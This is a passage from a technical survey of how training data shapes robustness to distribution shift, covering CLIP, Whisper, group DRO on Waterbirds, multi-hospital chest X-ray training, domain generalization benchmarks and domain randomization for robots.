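With this gain, EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 that the baseline predicts. The ResNet-101 gained nothing from a collection 300 times the size of ImageNet, so size alone can't explain the gain. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, and on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness. This would be expected if robustness depends on where the pictures come from, since a random half of ImageNet has the same sources as the whole. Taori and colleagues add that size might matter only in datasets larger than ImageNet, which this experiment couldn't test.

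Results on ImageNet-A differed from those on the other natural tests. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select its pictures scored close to chance. Among more accurate models, each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. So a test set made from one model's mistakes is very hard for similar models, and later models can improve on it quickly without becoming more robust in general.

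### Exceptions on video frames and artwork

Adversarial training did help with one kind of natural variation, the differences between neighbouring video frames. Two tests score a model on whichever frame it handles worst among nearby frames that a person would find almost identical. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because the differences between neighbouring frames are small, like the perturbations the models trained on.

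However, adversarial training had also lowered these models' ordinary accuracy. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts on the worst frames of the first test, and 0.7 points less accurate on those of the second. The ordinary network was therefore still the better choice for getting the most correct answers on video.

The other exception is ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. One adversarially trained network with extra denoising layers reached 22.7 points there, and its accuracy was 5.7 points above that of the network it came from. Some models trained on extra data reached 29.1 points.

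### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

The gains from data became much larger with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists similar for an image and its own text, and less similar for mismatched pairs. To classify an image, CLIP compares its list with those of short texts written for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the class with the most similar list is chosen. This requires no training on ImageNet.

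Most earlier models lost about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lost about 6. But CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of the smaller drop: the size of the training set, the training distribution, learning from text, the use of text prompts when classifying, and the contrastive loss (which compares matching and mismatched pairs).

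They ruled out size by citing the earlier experiments in which random fractions of a dataset gave the same effective robustness as the whole.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of learning from text by training models on the same pictures with either captions or class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the original titles, descriptions and tags could be recovered from there. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 ImageNet training pictures with their original text, which mentions the class in 94% of cases. CLIP models trained on the pictures and text showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on most natural shifts as ordinary classifiers trained on the pictures and labels. Neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.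 Starting from OpenAI's own text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Their second dataset tested the reverse case, varied pictures with almost no text. It came from YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does give extra robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to match two altered copies of the same picture. Then they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures that matched exactly one class, replaced the captions with class labels and trained the network as an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP on the full captioned set. Its effective robustness was also similar to CLIP's.

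The prompts did not matter either. In more than a hundred experiments with different wordings, some raised effective robustness, but only by making the classifier less accurate. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, since a guess is no less accurate on shifted data than on the original data. Finally, networks trained on ImageNet pictures with various contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

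The remaining explanation was the training distribution. There was also direct evidence for it, since switching from ImageNet to Flickr pictures changed robustness with or without text. Fang and colleagues conclude that text helps indirectly, by letting developers use hundreds of millions of varied, unlabelled pictures.

They make a strong case about what does not cause the robustness but a weaker one about what does, because "the training distribution" covers subjects, cameras, countries, artistic styles and much else. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* also found a bias in the measure, so CLIP's smaller drop on ImageNetV2 may be partly due to CLIP not being especially familiar with ImageNet.

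The contrastive loss may still help with a different problem, training sets in which some classes are much more common than others. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, point out that CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in the same batch. A batch of 1,024 captions from ImageNet-Captions covers about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class is not always compared with the common ones. An ordinary classifier also became less biased towards common classes when it chose among a random subset of classes at each training step. More varied pictures within each class reduced the bias too, at the same dataset size.

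### A few million varied pictures

If variety matters more than size, a modest but varied dataset should go a long way. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on pictures of 100 ImageNet classes from several sources. The table gives accuracy in per cent on those classes, with the last column averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, renditions and sketches:

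| Training pictures | Standard | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| About 120,000 from ImageNet and Flickr | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| About 240,000, half of them from OpenImages | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| About 1.2 million from ImageNet (all 1,000 classes) | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| About 1.2 million from several sources | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| About 2.4 million from several sources | 92.7 | 70.2 |

Training on the mixed set of 1.2 million pictures gave lower standard accuracy than training on ImageNet, but accuracy on shifted data was 15 points higher. When trained on 2.4 million pictures, the network was about as robust as a CLIP model that used the same type of image network and was trained on 400 million. The comparison between the third and fourth rows is not perfectly fair, because only about a tenth of the pictures in the full ImageNet show the 100 classes in the test.

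Feuer and colleagues disagree with the view that only data matters. When trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, a 2014 network design scored 25% on sketches and a 2021 design scored 55%. Feuer and colleagues report accuracy on shifted data rather than effective robustness, so some of this gap reflects better recognition in general. But they found the gain was out of proportion to the gain in standard accuracy.

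### Different sources, and what mixing them does

Diverse data sources differ in the robustness they provide. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six public collections of 5 to 15 million captioned images each, from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and two broad crawls of the web. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, the set of household objects in odd positions. On renditions, Shutterstock and the two web crawls did much better than the rest. Models trained on all six sources followed the same line on ImageNetV2, so a developer who tested only on that set would have seen no difference in robustness.

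Mixing data sources produced effective robustness between that of the individual sources, rather than combining their strengths. Models trained on 7.5 million Flickr pictures and 7.5 million from the web crawl LAION lay on a line between the lines for models trained on 15 million pictures from either source alone. Using all 30 million raised accuracy but kept the models on the same intermediate line, and changing the proportions moved that line smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

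Nguyen and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple model. Each example is x = yθ + noise, where the label y is 1 or −1 and the direction θ depends on the source. The classifier is the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, so with two sources it points towards a weighted average of their directions. Its accuracy on a test set with direction t is Φ(k⟨t, θ⟩), where ⟨t, θ⟩ measures how well the test and training directions agree and k grows with the number of examples. (This assumes test directions of length 1 and equally noisy test sets.)

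Suppose source A has an agreement of 1.0 with a test set of photographs and 0.3 with a test set of sketches, while source B has agreements of 0.8 and 0.6. An equal mixture averages these to 0.9 and 0.45. The ratio of sketch agreement to photograph agreement is then 0.3 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.5 for the mixture. If a classifier is 84% accurate on photographs, Φ⁻¹ of its accuracy is 1, so its accuracy on sketches is Φ(0.3) = 62% with A, Φ(0.75) = 77% with B and Φ(0.5) = 69% with the mixture. More examples increase k, which raises both accuracies but does not change the ratio, so extra data from the same sources moves a model along its line rather than above it.

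Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers should test each source separately and take more data from the better ones, because sampling at random from all of them dilutes the best source. This is good advice when one expected shift matters most. A mixture is still attractive when the shift is unknown, because it does better than the worst source on every shift. They also found a low-compute way to predict the result of mixing, which is to train one model per source and average the models' outputs. The averaged models fell on the same line as a model trained on the combined data.

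### Removing familiar pictures from the training data

Researchers built test sets of sketches and renditions for ImageNet models, and ImageNet had almost no images like these. Web collections contain many of both, so a CLIP model may do well on sketches simply because it trained on them.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used a CLIP model's image embeddings to measure how similar each test picture was to its nearest neighbour among 200 million LAION images. The model was more accurate on pictures with closer neighbours, correctly classifying 35% of sketches with no similar training picture and up to 69% of those with a near duplicate.

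They then made LAION as unlike the test sets as ImageNet is. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that resembled the test picture more closely than that one did. For the sketch test, this removed 8.3 million images. A CLIP model trained on ImageNet and the remaining LAION images scored 44.8% on sketches, down from 50.2%. On renditions, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same standard accuracy would be expected to score only about 14% on sketches, so near copies of the test pictures explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

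But deleting the nearest sketches left millions of others in the training data. A model might still learn how drawings work from sketches of cats and chairs, even if it never saw a sketch of a particular dog. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, trained classifiers on these labels, and kept only images classified with very high confidence. This gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. At least 6% of the earlier, pruned dataset had been renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles.

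These are the average accuracies, in per cent, of CLIP models trained on 57 million images of different kinds:

| Training images | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap. However, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness on the natural photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as one trained on the full web mixture.

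### General features or familiar pictures

These results could mean that varied data teaches a model features that work anywhere, such as the shape of a dog. They could also mean only that varied data makes the model more likely to have trained on whatever the test contains.

For artwork, the evidence favors familiarity. It explains why accuracy fell sharply on renditions but not on photographs when the style was removed from training. It also explains why no source came first on more than one or two tests, as a source that taught generally useful features should have. Most of the 44.8% in the 2023 pruning experiment, which had looked like evidence for general features, now seems more likely to come from the sketches that remained in the training data.

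Even on artwork, a model's accuracy doesn't depend only on whether it saw similar images in training. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to training sets of photographs, models with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The models had evidently learned something from the photographs that carries over to drawings, although adding a rendition helped much more than adding a photograph.

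It is still unclear whether CLIP's robustness on ordinary photographs comes from general features or from similar images in its training data. Removing renditions from the training data did not eliminate its robustness on ObjectNet, and neither did removing the 266,000 images most like the test in the 2023 experiment (accuracy went from 44.0% to 43.7%). This fits the idea of general features, but the web also contains many photographs of household objects lying on their sides or seen from above, and neither experiment removed all of them. The experiment with sketches shows how much such remaining images can matter. Repeating it for photographs would be difficult because "taken from an unusual angle" has no clear boundary, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues give much the same reason for not attempting it with ImageNet-A.

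On either reading, it makes sense to collect data from the conditions in which a model will work. The readings differ on conditions that nobody thought to include. If models learn general features from diverse data, enough variety might cover those conditions too, but the results for renditions are a reason not to count on it.

### Speech recognition from one source and from many

Speech recognition provides a second comparison between narrow and varied data. Researchers have long used LibriSpeech, a set of about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings. They measure the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. By 2022, the best systems had an error rate of 1.4% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, compared with the 5.8% that earlier researchers had reported for people. But the same kind of system made about twice as many errors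 as a person on other recordings.

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper, an OpenAI system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with the transcripts found alongside it. They wanted variety in the sound but not in the quality of the transcripts, so they filtered out transcripts that other speech recognisers had produced, or that didn't match the audio. To see what varied data contributes, they compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a network fine-tuned on LibriSpeech that had the same error rate there (error in per cent):

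| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Common Voice (short recordings by volunteers) | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Interviews in African American English | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Average of 13 tests other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3 | 12.8 |

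On LibriSpeech alone, the two would have seemed equal. This Whisper model was very large, and its developers had also hidden random parts of the sound during training, a form of data augmentation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of varied data. The smallest Whisper model is better evidence of that effect, because it had only 39 million parameters and an error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech, yet was roughly as accurate on the other recordings as the best LibriSpeech-trained model.

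Radford and colleagues also added noise to the LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 models that had LibriSpeech in their training data. In nearly clean audio, with the speech 10,000 times as powerful as the noise (40 decibels), many of the 14 beat Whisper, as one would expect given their training data. As the noise grew, their errors increased faster than Whisper's. When the noise was pub chatter and the speech was less than ten times as powerful (below 10 decibels), all 14 did worse than Whisper. The original Whisper models were trained without added noise or other augmentation, and relied on the noise already in internet recordings.

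Varied data still has to be plentiful. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized model on random fractions of their dataset and measured its average error on 12 English test sets. With 3,405 hours of data, the error was 30.5%, about the same as that of the LibriSpeech-trained model in the table. It fell to 14.4% with 13,621 hours and to 10.9% with 54,486 hours, about a twelfth of the data. Using all 681,070 hours reduced it only to 9.9%.

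Whisper's performance in other languages seems to depend more on familiarity with the language. Its error rate in a language halved for every sixteenfold increase in training audio in that language, and the amount of audio explained 83% of the variation between languages (on logarithmic scales). Whisper did worse in Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than the amount of audio predicted, perhaps because they differ most from the European languages that dominate the data. A dataset can also be less varied than its labels suggest. Whisper's translation data seemed to include 9,000 hours of Welsh, but most of it was English that a program had misidentified.

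### Natural shifts in 2025 and 2026

Varied training data is still the standard explanation for robustness in speech recognition. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, attributes Whisper's robustness to background noise, accents and speaking styles to the size and diversity of its training set.

Web-scale training has made older tests of image models harder to interpret. A small loss of accuracy on ImageNet-R used to mean that a model could cope with an unfamiliar style, but a current model trained on much of the web may already have seen that style. Tests that keep the kind of picture the same but change the place, equipment or collection method avoid some of this difficulty, and network design still makes a clear difference on them. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares a standard image network with a version that has quarter-turn symmetry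 built in. The symmetric version was 15.3 points more accurate when the two moved from one collection of pet photographs to a collection of dogs from another country. It was also 2.3 points better at detecting tumours in slides from other hospitals and 1.5 points better at recognising scenes from a different collection. These are differences in accuracy on shifted data, not in effective robustness, but they suggest that the standard network still loses considerable accuracy on natural shifts.

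Large and varied training sets haven't removed the older weakness to artificial changes either. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine types of everyday edits, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. The models were generally not robust to these edits, which changed the models' numerical descriptions of images and made classifiers that use those descriptions less accurate. Further training aimed at these edits made the models more stable without making them less useful.

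## Under-represented groups, misleading correlations and added data sources

A model trained on data from many sources can still be inaccurate for some groups in the data. The group may be rare, or the model may rely on a spurious feature, such as the background, that usually predicts the label, and fail on examples where it doesn't. Adding a source can create a misleading correlation of this kind. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding a second hospital's chest X-rays to a training set reduced accuracy in the worst group in 43% of cases.

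### Rare groups and stand-in features

Pictures of Africa, for example, are rare in the WILDS satellite data. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues, the training set has 1,582 pictures of Africa and 34,816 of Europe. Reducing the average loss on the European pictures by a given amount therefore lowers the overall average loss 22 times as much as the same reduction on the African pictures.

Waterbirds has both small groups and a spurious feature, the background. Its training pictures divide as follows:

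| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background gets 95% of these pictures right, but misclassifies all 240 in the two small groups. Training penalises this shortcut only on those 240 pictures, which a large network can memorise. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary networks evidently did so, since they classified every training picture correctly but had low worst-group accuracy on new pictures.

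### Giving small groups more weight

The simplest remedy is to draw training pictures from each group equally often. Pictures of waterbirds on land then make up a quarter of those drawn instead of 1.2%, so each of the 56 appears about 21 times as often.

Equal weights may not be the right ones, since some groups are harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues therefore let the weights follow the loss, in a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The program keeps a weight for each group, and the weights sum to 1. At each step it does the following:

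1. Draw a group g at random, and an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Adjust the model's parameters as usual, but multiply the size of the step by q_g.

Suppose η is 0.01 and there are four groups, one with a loss of 2.0 and three with a loss of 0.2. After 100 draws from each, the difficult group has 67% of the weight.

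Group DRO does little for a network that fits its training data perfectly, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. With normal settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group of the celebrity portraits. Sagawa and colleagues got better results by stopping training early or heavily penalising large parameters, which kept the network from fitting all its training data. With the heavy penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training did poorly on the small groups, with 21.3% accuracy in the worst group, while group DRO reached 84.6%. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

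In a broader search over settings, they compared all three approaches on Waterbirds, on recognising blond hair in the portraits, and on judging whether one sentence contradicts another (accuracy in per cent):

| | Birds, average | Birds, worst | Portraits, average | Portraits, worst | Sentences, average | Sentences, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 | 82.8 | 66.4 |
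| Equal group weights | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points but raised accuracy in the worst group by almost 28 points. Weighting the groups equally worked nearly as well on image data but failed on sentence data, apparently because it put too much emphasis on one rare group and too little on the others.

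### Balancing by discarding data

An engineer can also balance the groups by throwing examples away until all are as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 pictures. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this with the other methods, trying 50 combinations of settings for each. They added a set of online comments in which the task is to recognise toxic ones and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, a religion or a race. They report only worst-group accuracy (in per cent):

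| | Birds | Portraits | Sentences | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal group weights | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding to equal size | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Discarding 95% of the bird pictures gave the highest average score on Waterbirds, though group DRO's results varied by more than 3 points between runs. Ordinary training scored far above the 63.7% in the earlier study, so much of the apparent advantage of special methods on this dataset probably came from less thorough tuning of the baseline.

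Group DRO kept a clear lead on the sentences. Words like "never" appear in only about 7% of those examples, so a model has to learn other features. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there, because discarding data hurts the model more than the mild shortcut does.

All these figures depend on having group labels for a validation set, the held-out data used to choose among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy, without using group labels, worst-group accuracy dropped by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. A validation set is usually much smaller than a training set, so labeling it takes less work.

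So few pictures can be enough partly because the networks had already learned from ImageNet. Pretraining on more pictures helps further. Liu, Xu and colleagues pretrained the same transformer on either 1.3 million or 14.2 million ImageNet pictures, then trained it on balanced batches from Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 76.3% with the smaller pretraining set and 88.5% with the larger one.

### How a second hospital can do harm

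Suppose an engineer has trained a model on X-rays from hospital B, where 50% show a disease, and now adds X-rays from hospital A, where 10% do. Each hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable mark on its pictures. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of disease = evidence from the lungs + log-odds of disease at that hospital

The last term is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 at B and ln(0.1/0.9) = −ln 9, or about −2.2, at A. A model that minimises average loss therefore learns to subtract 2.2 whenever it detects A's mark. If a patient's lungs have an appearance that is five times as common in sick people as in healthy ones, the model gives a disease probability of 83% at B but 36% at A.

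To see the effect on accuracy, let the evidence be 2s, where s is a normal random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. The original model predicts disease whenever s is above 0. After the addition, it requires s to be above 1.10 at A. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent:

| | Trained on B | A added | A added, with equal disease rates |
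|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients at A | 84 | 46 | 84 |
| Healthy patients at A | 84 | 98 | 84 |
| All patients at A | 84 | 93 | 84 |
| All patients at B | 84 | 84 | 84 |

Adding A's data raises average accuracy at A by 9 points, but the model now misses more than half of A's sick patients. Both hospitals' data could be perfectly representative of their patients, as some laws require, and still have this effect. The 36% is a correct estimate of risk as long as A's disease rate stays at 10%. It becomes wrong if the mark no longer corresponds to that rate, for example if A opens a specialist chest clinic.

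Resampling so that half of each hospital's X-rays show the disease removes the problem. Of 1,000 X-rays from A, 100 show the disease, so the engineer keeps those and a random 100 of the 900 healthy ones. The hospital term is then zero at both hospitals, and the mark carries no information about the disease. However, this discards 800 X-rays and makes the model's probabilities too high for A's ordinary patients. To read them as risks, one must subtract 2.2 from the log-odds. Lowering the threshold for a positive result at A from 50% to 10% would change the decisions in the same way without discarding any X-rays, provided the system knows which hospital each one came from.

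### The chest X-ray study

Compton and colleagues tested the effect on four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as one hospital and using nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia. They trained one network on data from one hospital and another on data from that hospital and a second one, then tested both networks on both hospitals. The four groups were the sick and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals.

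Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 cases, even though the added pictures came from one of the hospitals in the test. With the training set kept at its original size, it fell in 51% of cases, so some of the benefit of adding a hospital comes from having more pictures. These counts include small drops, and many of the models were poor to begin with. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%.

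There is good evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and fell in the others. The hospital is also easy to recognise. A network trained to tell the four collections apart was right 73% of the time from a central square of 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 25% by chance. For most diseases, the results were worse when the disease was rarer in the added hospital than in the original one, as in the example above.

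Equalising the disease rates helped in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of those ended up better than training on data from one hospital alone. Equalising made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data. Compton and colleagues also cite theory showing that equalising can fail when the hospital can't be fully determined from the image. The label and hospital are then unrelated across the whole dataset but can still be related among images that look alike.

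### Choosing which sources to add

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, looked for a way to choose which hospitals' records to use before training a full model. They used records from 12 American intensive care units to predict which patients would die. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk of death to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. Adding one hospital's records could raise AUC at another by 0.08 or lower it by 0.01.

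Their method trains a simple classifier to tell the candidate hospital's records from those of the hospital where the model will be used. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that the candidate's records come from the candidate hospital. A score near 0.5 means the two hospitals' records are hard to tell apart, and a score near 1 means they differ a lot. When a model trained at one hospital was used at another, the score correlated weakly with the change in AUC (−0.30), but differences in patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with it.

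For one hospital, training on its own data gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of all the hospitals gave an intermediate 0.842, much as mixing web sources gave CLIP models intermediate robustness. But adding the similar hospitals' data lowered worst-group accuracy at this hospital from 75% to 50%, while at another hospital it raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably caused the drop, since each hospital had only 400 test patients to divide into groups. The score is also designed for a model that will work at one known hospital, and a developer who wants a model for unfamiliar hospitals might need the dissimilar data it excludes.

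### What the benchmarks found

Many researchers have tried to make better use of data from several domains by changing the training method. Some methods penalise a network when its internal features are distributed differently in different domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare eight specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. They left out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one, which required training 45,900 networks.

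Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the special methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results. For example, it scored 85.7% on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with the previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning.

As with Waterbirds, the results depended heavily on how the final model was chosen from those trained. One of the seven collections contains coloured digits, and the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain. When data from the test domain were used to choose the settings, it reached 70.2% on the coloured digits, against 58.5% for ordinary training. When only data from the training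 domains were used, both methods scored about 52%. Invariant risk minimisation could evidently find a better solution, but researchers could not reliably identify it without data from the test domain.

Models trained in the ordinary way lost accuracy under the real shifts in all ten WILDS datasets. Accuracy at recognising tumours, for example, fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one. Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large losses and left out several real shifts that did little harm, such as a change in where driving videos were recorded, so WILDS doesn't show how often shifts are serious.

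The three special methods gave a clear gain on only one dataset, the online comments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the other nine, the largest gain was 1.8 points. The comments are the only dataset where every test group also appears in the training data and nothing else changes between training and testing. Weighting can make a group's examples count more in training, but it can't supply examples from a hospital that isn't in the training data.

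Data augmentation worked better than group DRO on the tumour pictures. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained on blends of two pictures, with the labels blended to match, and reached 91.8% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 68.4% for group DRO.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, separated the kinds of shift by controlling the training data. They tested 19 methods on six image datasets and trained more than 85,000 models. In one set of experiments, a feature such as colour went with the label in training but not in the test. In another, some values of the feature were scarce, and in a third they were missing from training altogether. The most consistent methods were:

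| Shift | What helped most consistently |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Pictures altered by a network that learns to change only the nuisance feature |
| Scarce conditions | Earlier training on ImageNet |
| Unseen conditions | Earlier training on ImageNet, and standard image alterations |

No method was best in every case. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of simple objects but harmful on the tissue slides, where colour presumably helps to identify a tumour. ImageNet pretraining helped greatly on the four artificial datasets but not always on the two real ones. Wiles and colleagues are more optimistic than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz because they found gains over ordinary training. Most of those gains came from augmentation and pretraining, and methods designed for several domains rarely did much better than ordinary augmentation.

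### Pairs that differ only in what should not matter

If an engineer knows which feature is misleading, a small number of well-chosen examples can show the model what to ignore. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, use pairs of pictures such as the same bird on land and on water. CLIP, with its parameters kept fixed, turns each picture x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the program then works as follows:

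1. For each pair, compute the difference δ = φ(x) − φ(x′).
2. Average the products δδᵀ over all pairs, and find the r directions in which the differences are largest.
3. Remove those directions from the description of every training picture, and train a linear classifier on what remains.

For example, if changing the background mostly changed the first number in the list, the program would delete that number so the classifier could no longer use it. If r is too small, some information about the background remains, and if it is too large, the program also deletes information about the bird. Pairs that also differ in other ways make the directions less accurate.

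With 240 pairs, this raised worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds from 52.7% to 70.1%. Penalising the classifier when its outputs differed within a pair gave 66.8%. Group DRO reached 79.8% without any pairs, and 81.9% with the directions removed. Group labels for the whole training set therefore improved accuracy more than the pairs did here, but they take much more work to collect. Bai and colleagues also used group labels to choose their models, and they made the pairs with software, which is easy for birds pasted onto backgrounds but harder for X-rays.

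### Variation that breaks the link

Bai and colleagues also tested which pairs are useful, on pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object go with the type of car. They kept the total at 256 pairs and changed what varied within them. The middle columns give accuracy when the background or the object no longer matches the car in the usual way (all in per cent):

| Pairs | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Worst group |
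|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| 256 with different backgrounds | 88.5 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| 256 with different objects | 53.9 | 94.1 | 43.8 |
| 128 of each | 79.1 | 85.1 | 71.9 |

Varying only the background made the classifier worse when the object was misleading, so varying one spurious feature is no substitute for varying another. Variation helps when it breaks the link between the label and the particular feature the model would otherwise rely on.

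Adding more data doesn't remove a misleading correlation if the new data has the same correlation. If every group in Waterbirds were doubled, the background would still predict the type of bird correctly 95% of the time. Adding 1,001 waterbirds on land and 3,314 landbirds on water would instead make the background uninformative about the type of bird. In the hospital example, another 10,000 X-rays from A at its usual disease rate would not change the shift of 2.2, but adding 800 X-rays of sick patients from A to the original 1,000 would remove it.

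## Randomised simulation and varied conditions for robots and vehicles

Engineers who train a robot in simulation can easily change the lighting, the friction of a table or the weight of an object, so varied data takes little more effort to produce than uniform data. But no simulator copies the world exactly, and a controller trained in a single simulated setting often fails on the real machine. In domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulation so widely that the real world should fall within the range of simulated conditions. Controllers trained this way have worked on real robots without any training data from the real world. For robots that learn by imitating people, recording demonstrations in more places has helped more than recording more demonstrations in each place.

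### Random scenes for a real camera

Write ξ for the simulator's settings, such as friction and the position of each lamp, and p for the distribution from which the program draws them. If J(θ; ξ) is the score of a controller with parameters θ under the settings ξ, training looks for

θ̂ = argmax over θ of E[J(θ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that p does not need to match the real world, only to be wide enough to include it. The formula still gives an average, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends also reporting results for groups of conditions.

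In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks on simulated pictures alone to locate a block of known shape on a table. For each picture, the program chose up to ten other objects, the positions of everything on the table, the lights, the camera's position within a small box, and image noise. It covered every surface, including the robot's, with random plain colours, gradients or chequered patterns that were not meant to look realistic.

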